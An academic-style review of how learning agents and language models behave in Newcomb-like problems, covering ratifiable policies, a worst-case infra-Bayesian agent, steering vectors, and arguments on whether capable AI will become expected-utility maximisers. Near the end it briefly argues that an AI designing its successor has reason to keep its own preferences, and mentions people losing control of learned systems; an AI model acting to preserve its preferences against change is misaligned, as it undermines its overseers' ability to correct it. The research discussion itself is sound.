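Suppose that a learner ends up taking only the acts with the highest estimated value, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose every act is the best available given that the agent follows that policy. If some other act were better, the learner's estimates would eventually favour that act, and the learner would move towards it. Always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy in this version of Newcomb's problem. A learner that stops exploring early could still settle on one box, but only because it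 hasn't learned what taking both boxes would pay.

A problem can also have several ratifiable policies, some worse than others. If two copies get 2 each when both choose A, 1 each when both choose B and nothing when they differ, then always choosing B is ratifiable. A learner that has settled on B finds that A earns nothing, so it keeps choosing B.

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports an earlier experiment that seems to show the opposite, in which unmodified learning algorithms reach the maximum-expected-utility solution in Newcomb's problem. That term usually refers to taking one box. The two results are compatible if the experiments used different kinds of predictor. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself with some fixed accuracy. If it is right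 99% of the time about each act, then with their payoffs one box earns 9.9 on average and both boxes earn 5.1, so a value-based learner takes one box. The learner takes both boxes when the predictor knows only the probabilities from which the learner draws its act.

A trained agent's behaviour in Newcomb's problem is therefore poor evidence about which decision theory it follows. The same learning rule can produce a one-boxer or a two-boxer, depending on what the predictor had access to during training. How the agent is rewarded can matter too. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer, who calculates the expected utility of the agent's choice. The agent's behaviour can then depend on the overseer's decision theory as well as its own. For instance, if the overseer scores choices by CDT before anyone opens the box, an agent that wants a high score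 will take both boxes even if it would reason evidentially about its own money.

Some learners never settle. In Death in Damascus, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and dies if Death, who predicts the traveller's policy, has gone to the same city. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. The common ε-greedy learner can't settle on an even mixture, because it takes whichever act currently looks best except in rare random trials. As it comes to favour Aleppo, Death becomes more likely to go there, and Damascus starts to look safer.

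Softmax agents, another kind of learner, choose each act with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated reward, so they can settle on mixtures of acts. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of Death in Damascus where the reward is 10 for surviving and 5 for dying in Aleppo. The best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and the agents reliably found it if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But the same paper constructs a problem with three acts and a single ratifiable policy, and proves that softmax agents almost surely never settle on that policy, even if they reduce their randomness slowly.

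Rock-paper-scissors may be another such case if the opponent copies the learner's probabilities and the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. In five runs, an ε-greedy learner kept switching between acts, staying with each one for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues suspect but have not proved that the learner's long-run frequencies never settle either.

All these learners maximise at the level of acts. They average rewards because their update rules do, so they aren't evidence that training would lead an agent to satisfy independence if nothing in its design already favoured averaging. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that ε-greedy learners, though built to average rewards, count as irrational under axioms that Sunehag and Hutter proposed in 2015, because they sometimes explore at random.

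Learners that assign values directly to policies avoid the problem with Newcomb's boxes. In most of the earlier work that Bell and colleagues review, such learners come to follow the policy with the highest expected reward among those they consider. Such a learner would compare the 10 it earns by always taking one box with the 5 it earns by always taking both. The practical difficulty is that there are usually far more policies than acts to try.

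*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, describes environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done in situations that never arise. An agent that tracks only the rewards of its actual actions may miss what such an environment is responding to.

### An agent that ranks policies by their worst case

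In a follow-up, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) build an agent that chooses policies from the start. They use a theory for agents that can't assign sensible probabilities to everything they are unsure about. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses, works out each policy's expected reward under each hypothesis, and picks the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest.

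In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads the policy and fills the opaque box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so the policy is worth

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

This rises with p if 10(2α − 1) is more than 1, that is, if α is above 0.55. The agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it, which is the best policy in each case. Aryal and colleagues report that it also finds the best policies in Death in Damascus and the game between copies, where value-based learners can fail.

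But the agent did not learn any of this, because the programmers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It therefore had no worst case to guard against, and an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that ranked policies would have chosen the same policies. The paper claims that its agent takes one box for the correct reason and that an evidential agent does so for a wrong one. The experiment can't establish this, because both agents take the same box.

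The agent's design bears more directly on the independence axiom than this experiment does. When it makes an observation, it does not discard the branches that the observation rules out. It adds their expected reward to a running total, so that a policy's value after the observation, before rescaling, is

(expected reward in the remaining branches, at their original weights) + (expected reward in the branches ruled out)

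In the counterfactual mugging, an agent that kept such a record would pay after seeing heads, because it would still count half of $10,000 towards the value of a policy of paying. Aryal and colleagues did not test this, but they adopted the rule because it keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan.

Ranking policies by their worst case also violates independence. In Ellsberg's urn, 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow in unknown proportions. If the agent allows for every proportion, then in the worst case a bet on black has no chance of winning, and neither does a bet on yellow. Choosing between the two bets by coin toss wins a third of the time whatever the proportions. The agent therefore strictly prefers the toss to either bet, just as Garrabrant's couple prefer a toss to either city. So people can at least build an agent that keeps track of unobserved branches,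 sticks to its plans and does not maximise expected utility. This does not show whether training or self-modification would produce one.

This caution has drawbacks, as a further experiment shows. The agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, one of which gives a reward more often. In safe worlds the arms differ in no other way, but in risky worlds the arm that rewards more often also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The table gives the median amount by which each agent fell short of the best policy.

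| | Worst-case agent | Averaging agent with the right prior | Averaging agent with a badly wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of worlds risky | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% of worlds risky | 39.6 | 0.4 | not reported |

The averaging agent with the wrong prior gave risky worlds a probability of 1% when they were nearly certain. Someone who fears being that wrong has a reason to prefer the worst-case agent, but anyone whose prior is roughly right will do at least as well by averaging.

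### Language models and Newcomb's problem

Language models can discuss a decision problem as well as face one. Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset of questions on Newcomb-like reasoning in 2024. Answers to these questions are evidence of what a model writes about such problems, but a model might explain the case for taking one box well and still take both when its reward depends on the choice.

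Instructions can also tell a model which position to take. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines a technique meant to shift a model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction to its internal activity. One tendency it covers is taking one box, for which it uses a pair of instructions. One tells the model to answer as someone who trusts predictive systems and takes one box, and the other as someone who wants guaranteed rewards, doubts such systems and takes both.

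This contrast differs from the one between EDT and CDT. A causal theorist takes both boxes even if she trusts the predictor completely, whereas a model that takes both boxes under the second instruction may do so only because it distrusts the predictor. To tell causal reasoning from distrust, an experimenter would have to fix the predictor's accuracy, check that the model accepted it, and then vary whether the choice could still affect the prediction.

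Testing what a model does would require a predictor whose forecast affects what the model gets. A language model computes probabilities for what to write next and samples from them. Someone with a copy of the model and the random numbers used in sampling could predict its choice exactly, but with the copy alone they could predict only the probabilities. By the reasoning of Bell and colleagues, a value-based learner would come to take one box when facing the first predictor and both boxes when facing the second. They leave open how far their results extend to other training methods, such as those that adjust a policy's probabilities directly.

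### Would pressure against exploitation produce maximisers?

These experiments leave open what much more capable systems will be like. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) considers AI systems at least roughly as capable as people and rejects, as it stands, a common argument that they will maximise expected utility. The argument is that violating the axioms exposes an agent to money pumps, and that developers will remove weaknesses like that.

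The pressure doesn't apply to the continuity axiom, because nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss to an agent that violates it. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid even the smallest chance of some terrible outcome. That may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower chance of that outcome in return. The succession theorem also allows for this sort of agent, one that puts avoiding death ahead of any amount of money.

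Bales also doubts that capable systems will avoid every money pump. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if no member has them. A weakness matters only if somebody knows about it and can exploit it. An agent that satisfies all the axioms can still fall victim to fraud or threats, so developers might do better to improve its judgement of people or financial markets. Satisfying the axioms exactly can take more computation than any real system could manage.

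An AI system that helps design its successor may have a further reason to keep its preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor without this cycle must lack one of those preferences, and might prefer A to C instead. The successor would then pay to exchange C for A, even though the first system prefers C. An agent with Allais preferences likewise has no reason to want a successor with different preferences.

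The prediction may also be uninformative. An agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back appears to have circular preferences. But we could equally say that it wanted a banana at noon, a carrot at one and an apple at two, and that it maximised expected utility throughout. Bales concludes that the prediction is informative only if we can say something in advance about the system's utility function.

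The remaining, weaker prediction is that pressure against exploitation will push capable systems towards approximating expected-utility maximisers, mostly in situations they often meet and where somebody might really exploit them. Even this may be too strong for the independence axiom. The trader in Gustafsson's money pump makes nothing from a resolute agent, one that carries out its plans, whether or not it has a utility function. Developers who wanted to stop such losses could train an agent either to satisfy independence or to be resolute, and the losses alone give them no reason to choose independence. Bales mentions Garrabrant's objection only in a footnote and sets aside the dispute between decision theories.

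In 2022, Garrabrant said he did not expect learned systems to be updateless, or at least probably not by the time people lose control of them. He suggested that self-modifying systems might become updateless later, based on the same arguments that lead others to expect them to develop utility functions. Bales is unsure whether AI systems will modify themselves to avoid exploitation.

The results on value-based learners fit the first half of Garrabrant's prediction, since these learners judge each act by what follows it and give up the better policy in Newcomb's problem. The second half remains untested, because none of these experiments includes an agent that both reasons by logical dependence and can bind or rewrite itself. Topper's FDT agents can't change their procedure, and Bell and colleagues' learners change only through training. Testing the prediction would require agents that start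 with Allais preferences, understand their own code and can edit it. One could then see whether they adopted a utility function or kept their preferences and stopped updating.
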